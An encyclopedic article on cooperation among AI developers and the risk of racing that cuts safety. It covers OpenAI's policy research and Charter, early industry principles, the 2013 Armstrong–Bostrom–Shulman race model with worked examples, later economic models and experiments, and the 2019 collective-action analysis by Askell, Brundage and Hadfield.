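# Cooperation Among AI Developers in the Policy Research of AI Companies

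## AI companies' policy teams and the problem of competing on safety, 2015–2022

In policy research, cooperation among AI developers means that companies racing to build advanced AI systems each maintain an acceptable level of safety work, expecting their rivals to do the same, while still competing in everything else. Between 2015 and 2022, much of the thinking on this subject came from the companies themselves, above all from OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that Elon Musk and others started in 2015. OpenAI's policy researchers feared that developers in a race would skip tests and precautions to save time, even if they would all have preferred a slower, safer competition.

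They saw artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the end point of that race. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a one-page public statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No such system existed then, and the Charter called the timeline uncertain. The fear was about how companies would behave as they got close to AGI.

### Why developers expected a race

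Much of the worry rested on the belief that being first would bring large rewards. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn 2017) described the common view that the first team to a breakthrough wins the money, the prestige and the market power. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019), by three people at OpenAI, gave a more careful account. A company that is early can patent its method or keep it secret, sign up customers who will later find it costly to switch, and get hold of scarce chips, data and researchers before its competitors do. The paper also considered the more speculative possibility that progress might come in a sudden jump. A company whose tools for cyber attack and defence were more than a decade ahead of everyone else's could use them to undermine its competitors, and neither unhappy customers nor the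 courts would do much to restrain it.

Askell and colleagues did not claim that being first was certain to bring a large advantage. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, see what the market wants and wait until the rules are clear, and some economists hold that these advantages usually outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic cases, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount. Their argument depends on that condition, because a company that gains little from speed has little reason to sacrifice safety for it.

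AI developers also had few rules to follow. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early too, yet they do not push one another to lower safety standards. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and buyers have already made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. AI companies faced little of this pressure in 2019. Hardly any regulation dealt with AI specifically, and it was unclear who would be liable when an autonomous system hurt a bystander. Buyers could not judge the safety of a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a person), and often its makers could not either. A government that acted alone also risked driving companies abroad.

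The leading AI developers were few and closely matched. In June 2019, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told a committee of the US Congress that the computing power used in the largest AI projects had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Under Moore's Law, the rule of thumb for growth in computing, it would have grown 12-fold (Clark 2019, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). Spending on that scale tends to limit the number of leading developers. Cooperation seemed worth studying partly because a handful of companies can at least talk to each other. But a narrow gap between the leaders makes cooperation harder, since saving a few weeks on testing may decide who comes first.

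*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (OpenAI, 2019) illustrates how competition can weaken safety with a hypothetical company whose image recognition model performs very well. The company's engineers have not yet checked how the model does in the real world, and they know that their tests do not cover everything it can do. Fearing that a competitor will take the niche, the company releases the model anyway and gambles that its in-house testing was enough. It would have tested for longer if it had believed that the competitor was doing so too.

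OpenAI published more than any other company about the dangers of racing, and its Charter warned of a competitive race. In the same Charter, however, OpenAI declared that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough by itself.

### Two early statements on cooperation

Companies and researchers had stated in writing that they wanted to cooperate before anyone at OpenAI analysed such cooperation. On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, announced a nonprofit called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Suleyman (2016), writing for DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, described it as a forum for open discussion that would also develop best practices on hard ethical questions. The Partnership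 on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* also list Apple as a founding company, and according to the same page six board members from not-for-profit organisations joined in 2017. The Partnership is marking its tenth year in 2026.

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* set out eight principles that members endorse. In the last, members undertake to create "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers", which concerns how researchers should treat one another. Another commits them to working to keep AI technology robust and reliable. None of the eight covers competition between members or what a member should do if a rival releases something before it is ready.

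The Asilomar AI Principles addressed competition on safety more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, developed them around a conference that opened on 5 January 2017. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" (Future of Life Institute, *Asilomar AI Principles*, 2017). In the preceding principle, on research culture, the institute called for cooperation, trust and transparency in almost the same words as the Partnership.

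Before the meeting, the organisers condensed existing reports into a draft list and surveyed the attendees. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the text, and the organisers polled everyone on each version. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). So the idea that developers should cooperate on safety was hardly controversial among the attendees. But the principles did not bind any company, and they did not specify the safety standards, who would check them, or what a careful team should do once it suspected another of cutting corners.

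On 20 June 2019, people from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Partnership on AI attended a strategy meeting in San Francisco on cooperation over AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the meeting report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis on the need to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which safety gets cut.

### What a policy research team did

Large technology companies have long employed people to deal with governments. In a February 2019 interview, Clark said that a company usually has a former politician or lobbyist who speaks for it in the capital and an engineer at head office who understands the product, and that neither knows enough about the other's work. OpenAI's policy staff instead did their own research, published it under their own names, and worked alongside the engineers. The team expected technical familiarity from everyone it hired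 and cared much less about degrees.

Clark had been a technology reporter, most recently at Bloomberg, before OpenAI hired him as strategy and communications director, a post that included policy. Miles Brundage arrived in 2018 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and later became head of policy research. Amanda Askell was a philosopher with a doctorate in formal ethics. Her title was research scientist in ethics and policy, according to Girl Geek X's *Amanda Askell*. Gillian Hadfield, third author on the 2019 paper, had already proposed a regulatory framework for AI. Irene Solaiman, who had a background in social impact and fairness, came to lead public policy.

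The work divided roughly by temperament. In 80,000 Hours' February 2019 interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Clark credited Askell and Brundage with the fundamental ideas and called himself a translator who spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. As part of that role, he testified to Congress that June and asked the government to build up its own capacity to measure and forecast AI, something like a public weather service for the technology.

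The team also took part in decisions about what the company released. The interview took place on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a large language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text and can then write passages of its own. OpenAI held back the full model for fear of misuse and said so publicly. Clark compared the announcement to a lawnmower manufacturer opening its press campaign with the news that the mower leaks a little oil. Brundage conceded that other laboratories had withheld results before. He thought OpenAI's approach was new because the company gave misuse as its explicit reason and explained the decision in public, hoping that other laboratories would adopt the practice as a norm.

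Company commitments, papers and blog posts carried different weight. The Charter was a commitment by OpenAI as a whole, and in it the company promised, among other things, to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safer rival that came close to AGI first. The paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield appeared more than a year later and was not binding on anyone. It cites the Charter's promise as one example of a step that companies might take against racing, and then examines in general when such steps make sense for a company. On 10 July 2019 Askell, Brundage and Clark presented the results to a wider public on OpenAI's website. The promise came before the theory, which may partly explain why the paper reads as an account of cooperation in general and leaves aside how OpenAI's own promise would operate.

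An employer can also decide what its researchers may publish. When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish, Fortune (2024) reported. Clark had left long before to co-found Anthropic, a rival developer. OpenAI's policy work has since moved somewhat towards the older model that Clark described. In September 2026 the company hired three people for state-level policy, with ties to both main American parties and experience in industry, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). It has not entirely given up the other kind of work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, is to build a new team there on policy for the most advanced systems.

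### From nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that progress depended more on computing power than they had planned for, and that they would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. On 11 March OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which it called "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, which was 100 for the first investors, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

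On paper, the new structure protected the promises OpenAI had made in 2018. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake at a time, and those members could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the Charter came before their financial interests. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

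Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) accused OpenAI of switching sectors "willy-nilly" and asked what would become of its mission. The concern was reasonable, because a laboratory that needs billions from outsiders has to keep showing them that it is ahead or soon will be. OpenAI (2025) announced that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission alongside its shareholders' interests, and that the nonprofit would stay in control. The change removed the cap on investors' returns.

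OpenAI had also said in the 2019 announcement that it would concentrate on research and leave commercial products for later. Little more than a year later, in June 2020, it began to sell access to its language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's own machines. The developer can watch how customers use the model and cut off those who abuse it, which it cannot do once it has handed out copies. The Canadian company Cohere and the Israeli company AI21 Labs soon sold language models in a similar way. OpenAI now had direct competitors for paying customers, and a practical reason to agree with them on how to behave.

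The main texts of the period appeared in this order:

- 2013: Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, publish a mathematical model of teams that race to build advanced AI and can trade safety for speed.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- July 2019: Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analyse responsible development as a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating.
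- April 2020: Brundage and dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and nonprofits publish a report on how developers can make claims that outsiders are able to check.
- 2 June 2022: Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issue a joint recommendation on deploying language models.

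## How a race can push safety down: the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In a race to the bottom on safety, competitors cut safety work in turn, each to keep its place against the others. The hypothetical company in OpenAI's 2019 example made one such cut when it released its image recognition model too early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a cut like that pressures competitors to shorten their testing too. Companies might stop after dropping a few minor tests, or carry on until hardly any precautions remain.

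*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to find the equilibrium of such a race. Researchers at AI companies who later wrote about racing built on this work. The paper is short and makes strong assumptions. Its most surprising result is that the danger grows when teams learn how capable they and their rivals are.

### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value in that range equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is c − s, so raising s lowers the score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

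If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a safety level of 0.8 means a one-in-five risk of disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk, because only the winner's system runs.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e = 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A company that cared only about its profits, and expected a rival's success to wipe them out, would have an enmity of 1.

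A larger µ means capability matters more compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, most teams are too far apart in capability for cutting precautions to change their order. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops all its precautions beats any team that keeps them all.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They thought the first case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what staff and resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

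### What the teams choose

The teams that know nothing are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
- A win is worth s to it on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of s·e. The total gain is ε·s·e/µ.
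- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster likelier by ε. The total loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, so s·e/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as capability becomes more important.

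With private information, when each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions. For two teams with e = 1, the formula reduces to x/2, which is easy to check. If the rival follows that rule, its score is half its capability, so a team that chooses s wins whenever the rival's capability is below 2(x − s). This has probability 2(x − s)/µ. Losing is worth nothing at this level of enmity, so the team maximizes s·(x − s), which is largest at s = x/2. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction face the same problem, because a higher bid makes winning more likely but makes the win worth less.

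With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and only ∆, the best team's lead over the second, matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must choose safety below s − ∆. Winning that way is worth about s − ∆ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = ∆/e. At that level the second team has no reason to undercut the leader, but if the leader took any more precautions, it would lose the race.

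### Two teams, worked through

Let there be two teams and let µ be 1.5. The formulas then give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(2e) | 25% | 0% |
| Their own capability | x/(1 + e) | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | ∆/e | 52% | 30% |

The top row follows directly from the formula, which gives a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75 at e = 1 and 1.5, meaning full precautions, at e = 0.5. The other rows need averages. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of two thirds of µ, or 1, so with private information its average safety is 1/2 at high enmity and 1/1.5 at low enmity. The average lead is a third of µ, or 0.5. With public information and e = 1, average safety would also be 0.5, but safety cannot exceed 1 even when the lead does, which lowers the average to 0.48.

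In every cell of the table, the teams finish in the same order as they would if all took full precautions, and the most capable team wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates the teams' average payoff by multiplying the payoff from winning or losing a safe race by the expected safety level. At e = 1, each of the two teams can expect 0.5 if both are fully safe. In equilibrium, each gets 0.375 with no information, 0.25 with private information and 0.24 with public information. The teams therefore face a collective action problem, like the developers in the 2019 analysis by OpenAI's researchers.

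### Why knowing more makes the race more dangerous

A cut in safety does harm only if the team that makes it wins. A team that learns it is weak expects to lose, so it expects little harm from cutting safety and cuts deeply. Strong teams cannot use the same knowledge to be more careful. When weak teams give up precautions, their scores move closer to those of the strong teams, and a small advantage in score then decides more races. At e = 1, even a team with the maximum capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same level it would have chosen with no information about capabilities, and every weaker team chooses less.

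With public information, the risk depends on how close the race is. Take two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 at e = 1. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If both know both capabilities, the lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80%. With capabilities of 1.4 and 0.3, public information instead lowers the risk from 30% to zero, because the weaker team can see that it cannot win and the leader takes full precautions. At high enmity, close races are common and dangerous enough that the average risk is slightly higher than with private information.

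At e = 0.5, public information becomes safer than private information, because lower enmity raises safety much more when teams know each other's capabilities. With private information, a team's safety is its capability divided by 1 + e, so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the divisor only from 2 to 1.5. With public information, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, so halving enmity doubles safety, up to the maximum. The leader is then fully safe with a lead of 0.5, which happens in four races out of nine, compared with one in nine at e = 1. With private information, a team would need the maximum capability of 1.5 to be fully safe. The risk is equal under public and private information at an enmity of about 0.85.

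As enmity approaches zero, the risk disappears with public information but stays near 15% with private information. In the private case, teams of moderate strength still skimp on precautions because slowing down may let a weaker, less careful team win.

The reversal does not hold for every µ. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, private information is safer again, with a risk of about 5%, compared with 12% for public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak. That requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, one rival close behind is enough to make the winner take large risks.

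So the result applies to a particular kind of knowledge in a one-time race. It does not settle whether AI companies should tell each other what their systems can do, because that also depends on whether they can respond to what they learn.

### More teams, and more companies

Adding teams nearly always raises the risk in the model. At µ = 1.5 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 25% to 70% with no information and to about 75% in the other two cases. The exception is private information when capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more entrants. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge.

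Economists have since reached a similar conclusion about companies with a different model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm a fixed amount of resources to divide between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. They also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for the firms, but they still race.

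Dziuda explains this seemingly irrational choice in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so as long as others are racing, it may as well take part and hope to win. The 2013 model does not include this decision, because every team is in the race from the start and none can leave.

### Luck, losers and unequal rivals

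In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Real research involves a good deal of luck, so a laboratory that is behind may still finish first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the 2013 set-up for a race between two states and added luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the higher score wins. A lead of 0.2 in score gives a 55% chance of victory when decisiveness is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 10. When decisiveness is infinite, the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

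Luck usually makes the race safer, since a team gains less from cutting corners when the outcome depends partly on chance. For µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. In the 2013 model, where the team ahead always wins, the two risks are practically the same for those values, at about 49.5% each. The warning against public information therefore applies to races that the team slightly ahead is nearly certain to win. However much luck there is, teams that know nothing about any team's strength are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own, as in the 2013 model.

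Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force did not know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, believed it was far behind, and built its own in a hurry. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40. In October 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed that the race was close, and the US government gave new priority to its own delayed satellite project. Both cases fit the model's categories, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the American reaction may have had other causes.

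Another doubtful assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the AI industry, the company in second place releases its systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both rivals' safety count towards the overall risk. This makes the race more dangerous, because each rival then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. By their formula, if the winner and the loser contribute equally, the two teams with µ = 1.5, e = 1 and no information each cut their safety from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%.

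Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other, though they mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. It would matter most with public information, because the argument that leads to s = ∆/e uses only the second team's wish to overtake. A well-meaning leader with a hostile rival close behind would therefore cut its precautions as far as a hostile leader would. Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar when states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A careful state chooses less safety against a careless state than against another careful one.

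Hostility between the rivals also determines whether the one behind takes risks at all. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, a moderately hostile state that is behind holds back until it catches up with the leader.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. Some safety work, such as longer testing before release, does slow a company down, but other safety work makes the product better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can put pressure on safety, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome.

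The model can represent a milder version of this objection, in which a unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. This has the same effect as doubling µ, so the two teams at µ = 1.5 behave as if µ were 3. At e = 1, their risk falls from 25% to zero with no information, from 50% to 15% with private information, and from 52% to 30% with public information. When precautions slow teams less, the race to the bottom does not disappear, but it stops much sooner. If precautions did not slow teams at all, no team in the model would skimp on them.

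Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that AGI always arrives sooner when each firm has more resources. With fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources still lower the risk of catastrophe, because firms put some of them into safety. With more firms than that, they raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in one with few companies.

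### Races without a finish line

The most fundamental objection is to the assumption that the race ends when one team builds the decisive AI. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team sets its safety level only once, before that moment. AI companies have so far released one system after another, earned money from each and revised their precautions along the way. If there is no final prize, it is not obvious why anyone would risk everything to be first.

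Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replaced the single sprint with a race of many steps. Each step brings a small benefit, and the last brings a large prize. Unsafe players avoid the cost of precautions and move faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but they may suffer a setback that destroys everything they have earned. Players copy whichever strategy is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium, and over time some strategies spread.

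When the prize is close and large, the result depends on the probability of a setback. Two unsafe players finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so their payoff per step is 1.5 times as high, multiplied by their chance of escaping a setback. Safe play is better for the group if that product is below 1, which happens when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe play only spreads by itself when the probability is above 1 − 1/4.5, or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, the players drift into unsafe development although all would do better if they were safe. Below 0.33, unsafe development is better for everyone, and rules against it would do harm.

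If the prize is far away, the small benefits at each step outweigh it and safe strategies take over. So a race to the bottom requires companies to believe that a large prize is near. The simulation fits a large population of firms better than it fits the few leading AI companies, which watch one another and plan ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the prize. Two firms earn profits continuously, more when their own systems improve and less when their rival's do. Each can change its speed or stop at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

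Here a shared danger can restrain the firms without any agreement. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in which each firm considers just the current position. If the risk is high, racing is no longer such an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

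As a simplified case, suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms go at full speed, that safety research advances half as fast, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, they give up 5% a year in growth, so joint restraint pays better than joint racing once racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. Racing can remain an equilibrium above that level, because what is best for the pair is not always best for each firm.

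In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can respond to its rival's moves, and the prospect of a response helps keep both firms slow. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before the other responds. In the 2013 model, a team that learns about its rival can only change how much risk it takes. Teams in that model would need an outside agreement to achieve the same restraint, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested that friendlier teams might make one.

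Bargains are also possible when the race is not permanent. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some cases, neither side gains by breaking the pact.

### How much faster would companies race?

Most of these models give the direction of an effect but little indication of its size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts to estimate the size for three companies. The estimate covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule fixed the share of computing power they all spend on making systems more capable, at the level best for them jointly, the period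 would last 69 months and the probability would be about 4%.

These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of competition until companies would choose to race at that speed. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces the speed he assumes. The more useful part of the paper separates two reasons for haste that the 2013 model combines. Companies want to beat their rivals, and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. The wish to win accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which these reasons can be removed, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

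Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its discoveries immediately. In his model, companies would slow down to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. This seems to conflict with the 2013 model, where the worst case is two equally capable teams that know they are equal and take no precautions at all. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model can cut corners to gain a lead and keep it, while under Gan's complete openness everyone gets any gain at the same moment. Gan concedes that real companies publish late and hold some research back.

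The 2026 models differ on what one careful company can achieve. According to the University of Chicago article, a company that convincingly commits to a slower, safer course should cause its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's calculations, rivals slow down only partially, and a rule that binds every company has a much larger effect. The disagreement is partly one of degree, and it also depends on how the companies expect the rewards to be divided.

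### How people play such a game

All of the models have to assume how competitors respond to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. Players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. An unsafe move advanced a player by 1.5 steps and a safe move by one. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the payoffs for the same game as 2.4 for an unsafe move and 1.0 for a safe one if the opponent played safe, and 2.0 and 0.6 if the opponent did not. But unsafe moves also carried a growing risk of a setback, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

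The researchers found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, though they had expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. This fits poorly with models in which enough danger produces restraint. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move, since players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than those ahead, much as the weak teams do in the 2013 model.

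These later findings come from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and the effect of race position is barely significant in one version of that analysis and not significant in another. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disaster in the 2013 model ruins every team.

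## Cooperation as a collective action problem: OpenAI's 2019 analysis

Formal models of racing, such as the one from 2013, assume that precautions slow a team down and that winning is worth a good deal of risk. Askell and colleagues, writing at OpenAI in 2019, asked whether these assumptions hold for real companies and what might make companies careful even if they do. They argue that responsible development takes time and money, and that customers, courts and regulators give AI companies too little incentive to invest in it. Competition weakens that incentive further, so companies may each cut safety even if all of them would prefer more of it.

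### Why responsible development may not pay

The paper defines a system as responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks, given how bad the harm could be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. To meet this standard, a company has to test the system while building it, study its likely effects on society before release, and be willing to delay or drop it.

Testing and research cost money and take time, and delay is especially harmful to a company when being first is worth a lot. The safer product may also be less attractive, as with a self-driving car that is safer because its top speed is low. A company that refuses to build a facial recognition system because it threatens civil liberties gives up whatever the system would have earned.

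In a well-functioning market, a company would get back the money it spends on safety. Customers pay less for a product they know is dangerous, and accidents bring lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter rules. Economists who study product safety conclude that if companies and customers had perfect information, companies would spend about as much on safety as is best for society.

Askell and colleagues think AI falls well short of this, because few people can judge how safe a neural network is. A company that is too confident in its system will therefore spend too little on reducing the risk, and a regulator that cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lax. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way for customers to judge safety if the first serious failure is irreversible.

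AI systems can also harm people who never bought them. Brake faults endanger pedestrians as well as drivers, and in 2018 one led to a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars. Courts buy software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but the defendant suffers if the software is biased. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that nobody can trace them to one company. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so a company has little reason to consider the damage it couldn't pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and one of its examples is intimate imagery made with AI without the victim's consent.

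Regulators could correct for all this, but Askell and colleagues doubted that they would do so quickly or well. Badly designed rules can discourage innovation and even increase the danger to the public. Rules that only react to accidents may also come too late, because AI systems act much faster than people. Automated trading programs, for example, have caused sudden crashes in share prices.

However, a company that releases risky models may lose its users' trust, and in the long run this could give it more reason to be careful than short-term competition suggests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Askell and colleagues accept that this is true of companies that plan far enough ahead. But the incentive only works if customers find out about failures and know whose system caused them.

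The analysis treats companies as if they cared only about profit, while acknowledging that this is implausible. Employees and managers have other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, and these nearly always favour safety, so the assumption gives something like a worst case. The analysis also warns that describing companies this way can encourage them to behave accordingly.

### What competition adds

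A company certain to build a new kind of system first would still spend money on safety, up to the point where customers, courts and regulators no longer rewarded further spending. If several companies want to build the same system, and each would earn more from coming first than second, and more from second than third, then finishing sooner is worth more to each of them. They therefore move money from safety to whatever speeds up development. This happens even if safety work also speeds up development, as long as other spending speeds it up more.

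Once one company makes such a cut, the race to the bottom can go on until winning is barely worth anything to the winner. In an extreme case, a company might release a system it thinks is worse than no system at all, because it believes a rival's would be worse still.

If all the companies cut safety to a similar degree, they end up in much the same order as before but all worse off, like the teams in the 2013 model. This makes the race a collective action problem as Askell and colleagues define the term. The social theorist Jon Elster had used a stricter definition, under which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each party expects to do better by not cooperating, given what it thinks the others will do. Their definition includes companies that would be careful if they believed their rivals were careful too, and trust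 can lead those companies to cooperate.

Collective action problems among companies are sometimes good for everyone else. In a price war, sellers would earn more if they all kept their prices up, but each undercuts the others, so customers get cheaper goods. Competition law exists partly to protect this kind of rivalry. Pollution is different because it harms people outside the sale. A race to the bottom on safety resembles pollution if it leaves systems less safe than society would want.

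Underinvestment in safety is a collective action problem for developers only if it leaves systems less safe than the developers themselves would like. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. This matters because cooperation among companies can raise safety only to the level that suits the companies jointly. If some harm falls entirely on outsiders and never hurts the industry, companies that cooperate perfectly could still leave it in place, and only outside pressure would reduce it.

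Askell and colleagues find it most plausible that outside pressure also holds up the "bottom" in the drug industry. Alternatively, they suggest, trying to build a big technical lead may not be the best strategy in such races, or some unidentified factor may make cutting safety unattractive. If either explanation is right, it might also apply to AI, in which case the problem would be smaller than they fear.

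In their terms, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and defects if it does not. Two companies could both test their models thoroughly before release and still compete for customers, staff and research results. Business scholars call this mixture "coopetition".

### The two-company game

Askell and colleagues describe the choice with a simple game. Two companies each decide whether to cooperate or defect, and the payoff to each depends on what both do. For one of the companies, the payoffs are:

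| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The company cooperates** | a | b |
| **The company defects** | c | d |

So b is what a company gets if it alone is careful, and c is what it gets if it alone cuts corners. Let p be the company's trust, meaning the probability it gives to the rival's cooperating. Cooperating pays if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Askell and colleagues stop at this condition, but it is easy to solve for p. Moving the terms with p to one side and those with 1 − p to the other gives

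p·(a − c) > (1 − p)·(d − b).

The left side is what the company gains by matching a careful rival, weighted by the chance of having one. The right side is what it loses by being the only careful company, weighted by the chance of that. If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, both differences are positive, and cooperating pays whenever p is above the threshold

p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

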